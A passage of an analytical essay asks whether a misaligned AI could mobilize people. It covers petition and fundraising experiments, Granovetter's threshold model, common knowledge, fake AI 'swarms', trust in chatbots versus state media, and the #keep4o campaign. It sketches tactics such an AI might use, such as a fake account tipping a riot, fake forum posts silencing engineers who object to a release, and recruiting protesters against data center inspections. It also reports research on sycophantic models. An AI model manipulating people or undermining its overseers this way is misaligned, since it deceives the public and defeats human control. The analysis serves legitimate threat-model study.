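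The results for factual information are more convincing. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, as in the earlier attitude experiments, but it added only 16.2 points to signing, the least of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit promise added 20.6. A model that could combine all the methods added the most, 23.7 points. Since every strategy worked fairly well, the researchers suspect that the hard part is getting people to talk to the AI at all.

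An exploratory analysis found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the signatures they produced came mainly from existing supporters. This fits the thesis that propaganda mostly activates loyalties people already have. Experiments that measure only opinions can therefore miss the people an AI could mobilize most easily, because someone who already agreed and then signs shows no change of opinion.

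### Raising money for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their comparison of AI with human experts by testing whether AI could also beat professionals at getting people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £824,000 for Save the Children from about 22,600 donors. Each of the 2,888 participants chatted with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed something unrelated, and could then give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus.

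The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, a kind of information that had worked well in the petition study. Most of its advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, without a new conversation. They no longer detected an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The estimated gap between the two had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (95 percent confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). The follow-up was not originally planned, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

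The fading hardly matters to a charity, which keeps the money. An AI that needed people to keep turning up would have to keep asking them, and we can't tell from the follow-up whether a second request would have worked as well as the first.

### From a signature to a summer in Mississippi

All these acts took little time or money. Signing took a minute or two and required an email address, and participants in the fundraising experiment could donate at most £1, which they had only just received. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people deciding whether to do something dangerous.

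In 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, most of them white students from northern colleges, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching in "freedom schools". In June, while some of the volunteers were still in training, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three of the project's workers. McAdam found the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who applied but withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had more civil rights experience, and had more and closer ties to other participants than those who withdrew.

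*Activism and social linkages* (2017) describes the project's volunteers as "not appreciably more committed" to the cause than the no-shows, but better placed to act on their commitment because of their social ties.

Conviction may still matter. Everyone in McAdam's comparison had cared enough to volunteer for Mississippi, and a factor that everyone shares cannot explain who dropped out. The ties may also have reflected experience, since people who had spent years in the movement would have made friends there and known better what they were agreeing to. But a friend who is going can travel with you, share the danger and notice if you don't turn up. If friends did make the difference, an AI that persuaded people one at a time would get many promises, but fewer people would keep them.

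So we can infer little from a 20-point effect on a petition about how many people an AI could persuade to risk arrest. The petition study's own results are a reason for caution, since the AI barely increased the number of clicks. However, psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one afterward. Signers also gave the organization an email address and permission to use it. An AI could use a petition to find the few people worth asking for more, and it would not matter much that most signers would refuse.

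### How one person can stop a riot

Signing a petition is also something people can do alone. Many of the acts that worry people about AI mobilization, such as strikes, riots and blockades, are safer and more useful when others join in, so a person deciding whether to take part has to consider what everyone else will do.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave a simple mathematical account of how people decide whether to join a collective action such as a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will join once 50 others have.

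Imagine 100 people in a square whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so no one joins. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

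In general, let F(x) be the share of a crowd whose thresholds are no higher than x, with thresholds now measured as shares of the crowd. If r(t) is the share rioting at one moment, the share at the next is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25, spread around that average in a bell curve. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people rioted. When it was just over 12.2, nearly everyone did.

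Friendship changes the result too. Suppose 48 of the 100 people are rioting and one onlooker has a threshold of 50 percent. The onlooker should stay out. But suppose 20 people in the crowd are friends of the onlooker, 15 of those friends are rioting, and a friend counts for twice as much as a stranger. The onlooker then perceives

(15 × 2 + 33) / (20 × 2 + 80) = 63/120 = 52.5 percent

and joins.

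The example shows why average opinion is a poor guide to joint action, although real people don't know their thresholds exactly and can't count a crowd accurately. An AI could make thousands of people slightly more willing to strike without causing a strike, or it could start one by persuading a single person. In the second crowd, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would lead everyone to join, but the AI would have to find that person, and the rest of the crowd would have to see the person act.

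### What broadcasting adds

In Granovetter's square, people can watch what others do before they decide, but workers planning a walkout at noon on Friday all have to decide beforehand. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains why a message that reaches each of them may not be enough. If I will walk out only when my coworkers do, I need to know that they got the message too, and they need to know that I did. The message therefore has to be common knowledge.

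In Chwe's example, two coworkers are separated on a crowded bus when a friend on the sidewalk shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If both hear the shout but neither can see whether the other heard it, each may stay on the bus. Even if one sees the other look up, both may stay, because the one who looked up may not know that the other noticed.

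A public event solves this problem because the people in the audience can see one another, or at least know that the others are there. Chwe interprets ceremonies, rallies and even group dancing partly in this way. Television can have the same effect. In *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, Chwe describes the Super Bowl as the one program that everyone watches knowing that everyone else is watching. Advertising during it suits products that people want more when others have them, such as a new kind of computer. Chwe also found that makers of such products tend to advertise on more popular shows and pay more per viewer to do so. If advertising worked only by persuading each viewer separately, a viewer of a popular show should be worth no more to these companies than any other viewer.

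Broadcast propaganda can therefore help people act together even if it changes few minds. The Rwandans who listened to RTLM together outside a government office learned what the announcer wanted and saw who else was listening. Common knowledge may have contributed to RTLM's spillovers into neighboring villages, since militias had to act together. Chwe points out that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication, which makes sense if they fear coordination more than private doubts.

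Close friendships can create common knowledge as well. News travels slowly through a tight group of friends because they keep telling one another things they have already heard, but each knows what the others have heard. That could be one reason close ties mattered among the Mississippi volunteers.

### A soap opera heard alone and together

This idea is hard to test with ordinary broadcasts because they persuade individuals and create common knowledge at the same time. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms*, separated the two effects in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. With UNESCO, Arias arranged a one-hour audio soap opera about a husband who becomes violent, meant to discourage violence against women. The town hall had a loudspeaker on its roof, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some neighborhoods.

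Arias invited randomly chosen households within range of the loudspeaker to listen together in a cafeteria next door. Randomly chosen households out of range got the same program on a CD to play at home, and the people delivering it hinted that nobody else had it. A few days later, interviewers questioned 340 people and asked them to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women. The table compares each group with people who lived out of range and got no CD. The ranges show the estimates with and without adjustment for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall.

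| How people could hear the program | Effect on signing the petition, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alone, on a CD | −3 to +2 |
| Over the loudspeaker | +1 to +6 |
| Over the loudspeaker, with an invitation to listen together | +16 to +18 |

Only the last effect was statistically significant. People within range of the loudspeaker, invited or not, were also more likely to think their neighbors saw violence against women as a serious problem, but the CD did not change that belief.

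The slopes, rather than random assignment, determined who was within range, so the two parts of town may have differed in ways that Arias did not measure. The evidence for the invitation's effect is stronger, because Arias chose those households at random from within the loudspeaker's range. Even so, only about a quarter of the invited households sent anyone to the cafeteria. The effect may have come from knowing about the gathering, or from talking about the program afterward, which Arias could not separate from common knowledge. The CD group had only 59 people, so the study could have missed a 10-point increase in signing from the CD.

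This result seems to conflict with the British petition study, in which private conversations produced many signatures. One explanation is that a CD cannot answer questions or ask anyone to sign. Another is that the two petitions carried different risks. A Londoner risks little by signing an online petition about pigs, but a woman in a small town who signs one about violent husbands may have to face some of those men, so she has more reason to care whether others will support her. If risk explains the difference, private persuasion by AI should work best for acts that people can safely do alone.

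### Would anyone believe an AI's count of pledges?

One reply to this argument is that a single AI may be talking to millions of people at once, so it can track who has agreed to act. It could tell each of them that 500 people in their city have promised to come to a demonstration on Saturday, and that all 500 have received the same message. If everyone believed the message, it would work as well as a broadcast.

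No experiment has tested that reply directly, but the one with CDs in Quialana comes fairly close. The characters in the soap opera said that beating women was wrong and that the citizens of Quialana believed so too. People who heard this in private were no more likely to think that their neighbors held that belief.

A chatbot's user has little reason to believe what it says about how many others have pledged to act. Anyone who wants a large turnout has a motive to exaggerate the number, and the user cannot check it by looking around. Suppose a woman will march only if at least 100 others do, and an AI tells her that 500 have pledged. If she suspects that half of the pledges are invented and expects a quarter of the real pledgers to come, she will expect about 60 people and stay at home. An AI can also say something different to each person, which helps it answer objections but makes it harder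 for anyone to be sure that the others heard the same thing.

People might still be too trusting, as participants were in the comparison with human experts. But the AI's false claims in that study were about public policy, and participants risked nothing by believing them. Someone about to risk a job or an arrest has a much stronger reason to check with a friend. A false claim about how many people will attend is also hard to use twice, because those who turn up will see how many others came.

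An AI could make an honest count believable by publishing the names of those who had pledged, putting them in a group call, or beginning with small public acts that let supporters see one another. It could also use conditional pledges, as crowdfunding sites do when they charge nobody until enough people have promised to pay. Conditional pledges work well for money, which a site can collect automatically, but less well for a blockade, since nothing forces people to come once the target has been met.

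Most of these methods also reduce a misaligned AI's secrecy and control. The police can use a published list of names. People in a group call can compare what the AI told each of them, and once they know one another they can organize without it. The AI could also broadcast the same announcement to everyone at once, but the company that runs the AI would hear it too.

These drawbacks matter less if the cause is legal and popular. An AI that wanted a lawful protest against data center inspections could let its recruits meet, because they would learn from one another that they all oppose the inspections.

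### Crowds that do not exist

An AI could fake a crowd instead of reporting on one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms", large sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, work toward shared aims while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, write that a swarm behaves "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism." The accounts could enter many online communities at once and express the same view in each community's own style. To readers, this would look like many independent people agreeing, and since people often follow their peers, some would change their views to match.

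Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms might push people to act, perhaps by working at the edges of social networks, where mobilization often begins. In Granovetter's second crowd, one fake rioter could be enough. One person is rioting, and two others will join if they see a second rioter. When the fake appears, both join. There are now three real rioters and one fake, enough to bring in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4. Soon all 100 are rioting, and the fake is no longer needed.

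Fake accounts can make a protest look popular beforehand, but only real people can attend it. The deception works if enough of them come; otherwise, they learn that someone misled them. The method is more reliable when the action itself happens online, as with a boycott announcement or a flood of complaints to a regulator, because participants never see who is missing.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possible rather than observed. Most of the covert AI campaigns that companies have exposed so far attracted little attention from real people. According to the article, the method is also limited because people trust platforms and other users less as they learn that much of what they read online may come from AI, and some retreat to private groups or established news outlets. People who no longer believe online crowds are real will look to friends and coworkers for signs of support,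 which are the hardest for AI to imitate.

Faking a crowd may be more useful for preventing joint action than for starting it. Schroeder and colleagues mention voter suppression, and harassment that drives people out of public life. Discouragement is also harder to detect than false encouragement. Suppose 50 engineers at an AI company would each refuse to release a dangerous model if they thought 20 colleagues would join them. Fake posts on an anonymous staff forum might convince each engineer that hardly anyone else objected. All 50 would then keep quiet, so none of them would learn that enough colleagues shared their objection.

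## Do people trust AI assistants more than state-controlled media?

Fake posts will silence an engineer only if the engineer trusts the forum they appear on. Trust here can mean believing that a source is accurate, that it means well, or that it can carry out its promises or threats. A German who secretly listened to the BBC in 1943 could believe its news while British bombers were attacking his city, and he could believe the Gestapo's threats without thinking it honest or kind.

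A reputation for accuracy can be enough for a propagandist to get people to accept a fact. Getting them to risk something is harder, because they will also wonder whose interests the request serves and whether the sacrifice will achieve anything. Most surveys measure only one of these kinds of trust, so their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment at Yale in which history students read short articles on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article carried the name of either a source most students trusted or one most distrusted. Some read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that the same text came from *Pravda*. Ninety-four percent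 of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1 percent considered *Pravda* trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then right after reading and again four weeks later. The table shows the share of cases in which opinion moved toward the article's position, minus the share in which it moved away, for the 61 students who attended all three times.

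| When the students answered | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned about as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, so they had absorbed the articles they rejected. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting an argument with its source, so their reason for rejecting the argument fades faster than the argument itself. This delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source became known as the sleeper effect.

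Most of the convergence in the table comes from the trusted sources losing influence. Hovland and Weiss tested whether the two groups changed differently, and that doesn't establish that the distrusted sources gained any. According to *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia article, later research found the effect weaker and less reliable than psychologists had thought. But a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that it does occur under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. The students were also a captive audience, whereas people outside a classroom who distrust *Pravda* mostly don't read it.

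The sleeper effect could help an AI spread a claim among people who distrust AI, if they read the claim at all. It would do much less to get them to agree to a request, because people usually know who is asking when they decide. In a 1953 follow-up, Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source restored the difference in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted sources.

### After Stalingrad

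Nazi propagandists had an easy task while Germany was winning. In November 1942, Hitler told an audience in Munich that his troops held Stalingrad except for a few small pockets. On February 3, 1943, German radio announced that the Sixth Army had fought there to its last breath, although about 90,000 of its men had surrendered. Soviet stations broadcast the names of prisoners, and some German families broke the law to listen.

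In *Nazi domestic propaganda and popular response, 1943-45*, Kirwin (1979) finds that Germans noticed the growing gap between the official news and the war. The news lost its reputation for truth, and people relied more on rumors, foreign radio and soldiers' accounts from the front. The government also promised retaliation for the Allied bombing. Goebbels did so in June 1943, but the first flying bombs did not hit London until a year later, and German cities burned in the meantime. Germans therefore had reason to doubt the regime's ability to keep its promises as well as the accuracy of its news.

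Military news is unusually easy to check when millions of families have a son at the front. People had no comparable way to check Nazi claims about a Jewish world conspiracy, so we cannot assume that they stopped believing those claims at the same rate.

Most Germans nonetheless went on working and fighting until 1945. The regime's threats remained believable because its courts were executing people for defeatism, and many Germans expected the Red Army to take revenge. A state can keep people obedient for years after they stop believing its news. An AI without a state would have no way to force people to obey once they stopped believing it.

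### Why Putin's supporters trust state media

Crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government in Huang's Chinese experiment. Yet most Russians kept getting their news from state outlets through two decades of Vladimir Putin's rule, even while independent sites were freely available online. Shirikov (2022), in *Rethinking Propaganda*, argues that state media gave these Russians something they valued. Putin was popular from the start, so his media mainly had to keep his existing supporters. They did this by repeating what those supporters already thought about Russia's humiliation in the 1990s, the West's hostility and the Soviet victory in 1945, which led viewers to conclude that the state channels were on their side. Shirikov calls this "affirmation propaganda".

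In 2020 Shirikov recruited about 15,600 Russians through social media for a quiz in which they guessed whether news stories were true. He randomly attributed the stories to a state outlet or an independent one. Putin's supporters were more likely to believe a story with the state outlet's name on it, and a nationally representative survey of about 1,600 people gave the same result. But when the story was critical of Russia, the state outlet's advantage disappeared. In a third survey, many supporters recognized that state media favored the government and still rated them accurate and trustworthy.

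State media attract viewers through their content as well as their name. In *Preferring Propaganda*, Blum (2023) ran a "blind taste test" that showed Russians news items without identifying the source. Regular viewers of state news still preferred the items from state media.

Shirikov also gives a formal argument that a broadcaster cannot please both the government's critics and its supporters if their views are far enough apart. Admitting the government's failures makes state media look more accurate to critics and less accurate to supporters. State media are therefore partly constrained by what their audience already believes, and they can introduce a new idea only by attaching it to old ones. According to an article in Russia.Post, years of accumulated trust helped Putin get Russians to believe stories about Nazis and "bioweapon labs" in Ukraine, but the stories also worked because they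 drew on existing resentments and on condescension toward other former Soviet nations.

### Would people tell a pollster the truth?

Surveys from dictatorships often report very high trust. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) gives China a score of 80 on its Trust Index, tied with the United Arab Emirates for the highest of 28 countries, which do not include Russia. The United States scores 47. The index averages the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations, so it does not measure trust in state media.

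A bigger problem is that people may be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment, which works as follows:

1. One random group sees a list of harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true of them, without revealing which.
2. A second random group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the Communist Party".
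3. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.6, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

Carter, Carter and Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 percent of people in China said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments suggested that only 50 to 70 percent did. Frye and colleagues found a smaller gap in Russia in early 2015. They used the same method to estimate support for Putin at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said openly. That was seven years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when honest answers became much more dangerous.

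These experiments measured support for rulers, not trust in their media, but they suggest that a figure like China's 80 should be lowered considerably before it is compared with one from a democracy. Shirikov's quiz is less exposed to answers given out of fear, because he compared reactions to the same story under different names, and few people would think it dangerous to guess wrong about a news item.

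### Trust in "AI" and trust in a chatbot

People answer differently when asked about AI in general than when asked about an assistant they use. Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries how they felt about "the growing use of AI". In the United States, 17 percent embraced it and 49 percent rejected it. Britain and Germany were similar, but in China 54 percent embraced it and 10 percent rejected it. Someone could reject the growing use of AI because of lost jobs or electricity bills and still believe a chatbot's answer about a rash.

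*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66 percent of people used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. The Ipsos polls in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) use narrower questions, such as whether people trust that AI will not discriminate and that companies that use AI will protect their data.

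The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20 percent of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44 percent among chatbot users and 17 percent among everyone else. Using a chatbot may build trust, but people who trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them, and a single survey cannot separate these effects. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news.

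The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs regular online surveys about AI, asks people whether they trust AI chatbots to "act in their best interests" and AI companies to "do what is right", according to its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55 percent of people trust the chatbots, while only about 34 percent trust the companies.

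| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman, United States | The growing use of AI | 17% embrace it, 49% reject it |
| Gillespie and colleagues | AI systems | 46% willing to trust them |
| Reuters Institute | News from AI chatbots | 20% of everyone trust it, 44% of users |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Chatbots, to act in people's best interests | 55% trust them |
| Collective Intelligence Project | AI companies, to do what is right | About 34% trust them |

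Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in one round of about 1,050 people, 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could therefore be anything from 30 percent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted the chatbot, to 58 percent, if nobody trusted both. These figures suggest a different reading of the project's best-known claim, that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.

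The results also vary. Another of the project's summaries, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, puts trust in chatbots at 50 percent across three rounds. About 43 percent of participants in one round used AI for emotional support at least weekly, so people who join an online discussion of AI probably like chatbots more than most people do.

None of these surveys has people rate a chatbot and state television on the same scale. Trust in elected representatives is a poor proxy for trust in state media, and the Reuters comparison covers the news as a whole. In China, trust in chatbots is hard to separate from trust in state media because the government requires chatbots to follow its rules on political content. A user who trusts a Chinese chatbot on politics is therefore partly trusting the censors.

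The answer probably depends on whom you ask. Putin's supporters seem to trust state media to be accurate and on their side, and they would probably believe state media over a foreign chatbot that contradicted it. In democracies, people who use chatbots often trust them to mean well, but fewer than half trust them on the news.

### The assistant that agrees

Assistants may also earn trust by telling people what they want to hear. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants, which often changed correct answers when users questioned them. One likely cause is that companies train models partly on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

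In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Shirikov describes a similar process, in which the audience rewards agreement and the source comes to supply more of it, though OpenAI had not set out to affirm anyone's politics.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested whether agreement produces trust. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

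The survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 percent of people reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8 percent less certain. Some of those who felt more certain may simply have looked something up and found they were right.

The limit in Shirikov's formal argument does not apply to chatbots. State television must broadcast the same message to supporters and critics, but a chatbot can agree with a nationalist in one conversation and a liberal in the next, without either seeing the other's conversation.

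But an assistant that earns trust by agreeing with people may lose it when it disagrees. Russian state outlets had no advantage with Putin's supporters once they seemed to publish criticism. A sycophantic AI would be good at encouraging people to do what they already wanted, but it would struggle to get them to do anything else because it would back down at the first objection. An AI recruiting for its own aim would have to be agreeable most of the time and firm when that aim required it, which takes more judgment than flattery.

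### State media inside the chatbot

State media can also reach people through AI. Hannah Waight and colleagues found material scripted by the Chinese state in the text that companies use to train language models. When they gave an openly available model extra training on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favorable. Commercial models also gave more favorable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. Across many countries, models gave more favorable answers about governments in the languages of places with less press freedom. This cross-country pattern is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how state media could produce it.

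This can happen without anyone intending it. If a government censors its critics but publishes freely itself, it will supply much of the text available in its language, and a company that collects that text will train its models on it.

Some governments may be deliberately trying to get propaganda into chatbots' answers. In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard reported that a pro-Russian network of sites called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently written more for search engines and AI systems than for readers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Because NewsGuard chose claims from the network, that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots with a different set of questions and found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated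 disinformation. The chatbots mostly referred to the network on obscure topics that reliable outlets had not covered, which suggests that propagandists would have the most influence on such topics.

A Russian claim repeated by a chatbot is separated from its source immediately, whereas the sleeper effect takes weeks. Almost none of the Yale students would have trusted *Pravda*, but a reader who gets the claim from a chatbot has no reason to think of Russia. The reader could check the original source. The Reuters Institute found that, among people who click through, chatbot users are more likely than search users to do so to verify the news. But fewer than half of those who get news from chatbots say they click through often, and a third of users ask the chatbot itself whether a news source is reliable.

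### From useful answers to sacrifice

People who trust a chatbot's answers do not automatically trust its instructions. *How the World Lives with AI*, from the Global Dialogues project, reports that more than half of people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but only 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* finds that people may accept AI acting for them under "recoverable conditions", where a person can still step in and put things right. Acting on a call to mobilize can lead to arrest or a lost career, which are hard to recover from.

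Russia's experience suggests that even well-established trust in state media may not make people willing to fight. In September 2022, after seven months in which state media had presented the war as a defense of the nation, Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country within weeks. The government has since filled the ranks largely by paying recruits large bonuses. Many of those who left had probably never trusted state television, but the state would not have needed to pay so much if faithful viewers had been eager to fight. Riddle's *Informational policy*, an article about Russian opinion, notes that the same news item can rouse one viewer and lead another to disengage from the war. A public that trusts its government but stays at home is still useful to that government, but similar trust would not be enough for an AI that needs volunteers.

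The request itself can also destroy the trust behind it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her assistant has aims of its own. She believes that an assistant with such aims would ask her to risk arrest for a cause with a probability of 1 in 10, and that an ordinary one would do so with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it asks, the chance that it has aims of its own becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91 percent.

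A small request is much less revealing. If an ordinary assistant has a 1 in 20 chance of suggesting that she sign a petition, and one with its own aims has a 1 in 10 chance, a single suggestion raises her suspicion only from 1 to 2 percent. Ten independent suggestions would also raise it to about 91 percent. The numbers are invented and people do not calculate like this, but many would wonder why a homework assistant was asking them to join a blockade.

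Trust collapses faster when people can check what they are told. Germans lost faith in the war news when soldiers came home and contradicted it. People can catch a chatbot's mistakes about recipes or train times just as easily, but in the persuasion experiments they could hardly tell when an AI's political claims were false. People could therefore keep trusting an AI on everyday matters while it misled them on public ones. But if one user published proof that it had been recruiting, millions of others who use the same model would have reason to suspect it that day. Germans who doubted the official news had to find out from rumors whether others doubted it too.

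AI assistants could lose trust without losing users. *AI Trust Report 2026*, by Laughlin (2026) of the polling company Morning Consult, reports that trust in AI brands is falling even as more people use them, and that 60 percent of them are in the most distrusted quarter of more than 3,000 brands. People will apparently keep using an assistant whose maker they distrust, much as Britons listened to Lord Haw-Haw without wanting Germany to win.

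## Can people become loyal to an AI?

Using an assistant does not make someone loyal to it. Some users like their assistant, and a few defend it, giving up time, money or reputation to protect it. Some obey it, following its advice even when that requires great sacrifice. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, someone may follow a chatbot's instructions for repairing a boiler without caring about the chatbot, or love a chatbot but ignore all its advice about drinking.

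An AI seeking followers would need people to defend and obey it, so its number of users is a poor measure of loyalty. Replika has attracted more than 40 million users, but that figure doesn't show how many would protest if it closed.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The #keep4o campaign is the best-documented case of people defending an AI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces its history. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

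Users flooded an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask for GPT-4o back. One student told him that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Within days, paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth."

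In September, users discovered that ChatGPT was moving some emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners demanded the return of GPT-4o, the public release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a signed apology. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together if OpenAI refused. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

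The protests continued on a small scale. On February 28, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In May, supporters paid for a birthday video on a screen in Times Square, TechRadar reported. By October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition, but some campaigners, who had begun by demanding GPT-4o back, would now settle for a promise that OpenAI would not delete it. Their only success so far has been the model's return in August 2025.

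### Grief, habit and the loss of choice

Lai collected the English posts on X that carried the hashtag during nine days in August 2025, which came to 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and classified all of them. About 27 percent showed relational attachment, such as mourning a friend or thanking the model for its comfort. About 13 percent showed practical dependence, including one from a creative professional who had used GPT-4o as a business partner. The 6 percent that showed both are counted in each figure. Nearly 60 percent fitted none of the study's categories, so posts that openly expressed attachment were a minority even among campaigners, though some people who posted only a short slogan may also have felt strongly attached.

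Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into collective protest. The language of rights appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of other posts. It appeared in 51.6 percent of posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief showed no such pattern.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 51.6 percent comes from only 31 posts. Everyone in the sample was already posting under the hashtag, so the comparison cannot show what made them start. Complaining about a lost choice is also close in meaning to claiming a right to choose, so we would expect the two to appear together. Lai presents the results as associations, but the campaign's press release cited them as proof that the revolt was predictable.

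Lai also suggests that so few people moved to another chatbot because many GPT-4o users believed their companion existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Dissatisfied customers can usually leave or complain, but these users could not take their companions to a competitor, so they complained.

Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, which runs to March 2026, shows a similar mixture of motives. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. These shares are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o.

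People can also express attachment by talking about rights, which sounds more respectable. On July 15, 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms removed the AI companions that users had designed, the same day that new rules took effect telling companies not to encourage emotional dependence. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (roughly, "My AI lover disappeared this summer"). Some people complained to the platforms or sued them, insisting that they were defending their "digital intellectual property" and were not emotionally dependent, but the interviews suggest that they were. If American campaigners were also embarrassed to admit attachment, Lai's 27 percent is too low.

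### How far supporters went

The table compares how many people took part in different ways, and what each asked of them.

| What people did | Number of people | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day in January 2026 | Roughly 800,000, if ChatGPT had 800 million users | Usually a paid subscription |
| Signed the main petition by October 2026 | 23,930 | A minute or two |
| Posted under #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026 | 6,270 accounts | Some time, and the risk of ridicule |
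| Attended the February 2026 vigil | Just over 30 | A trip to OpenAI's headquarters |

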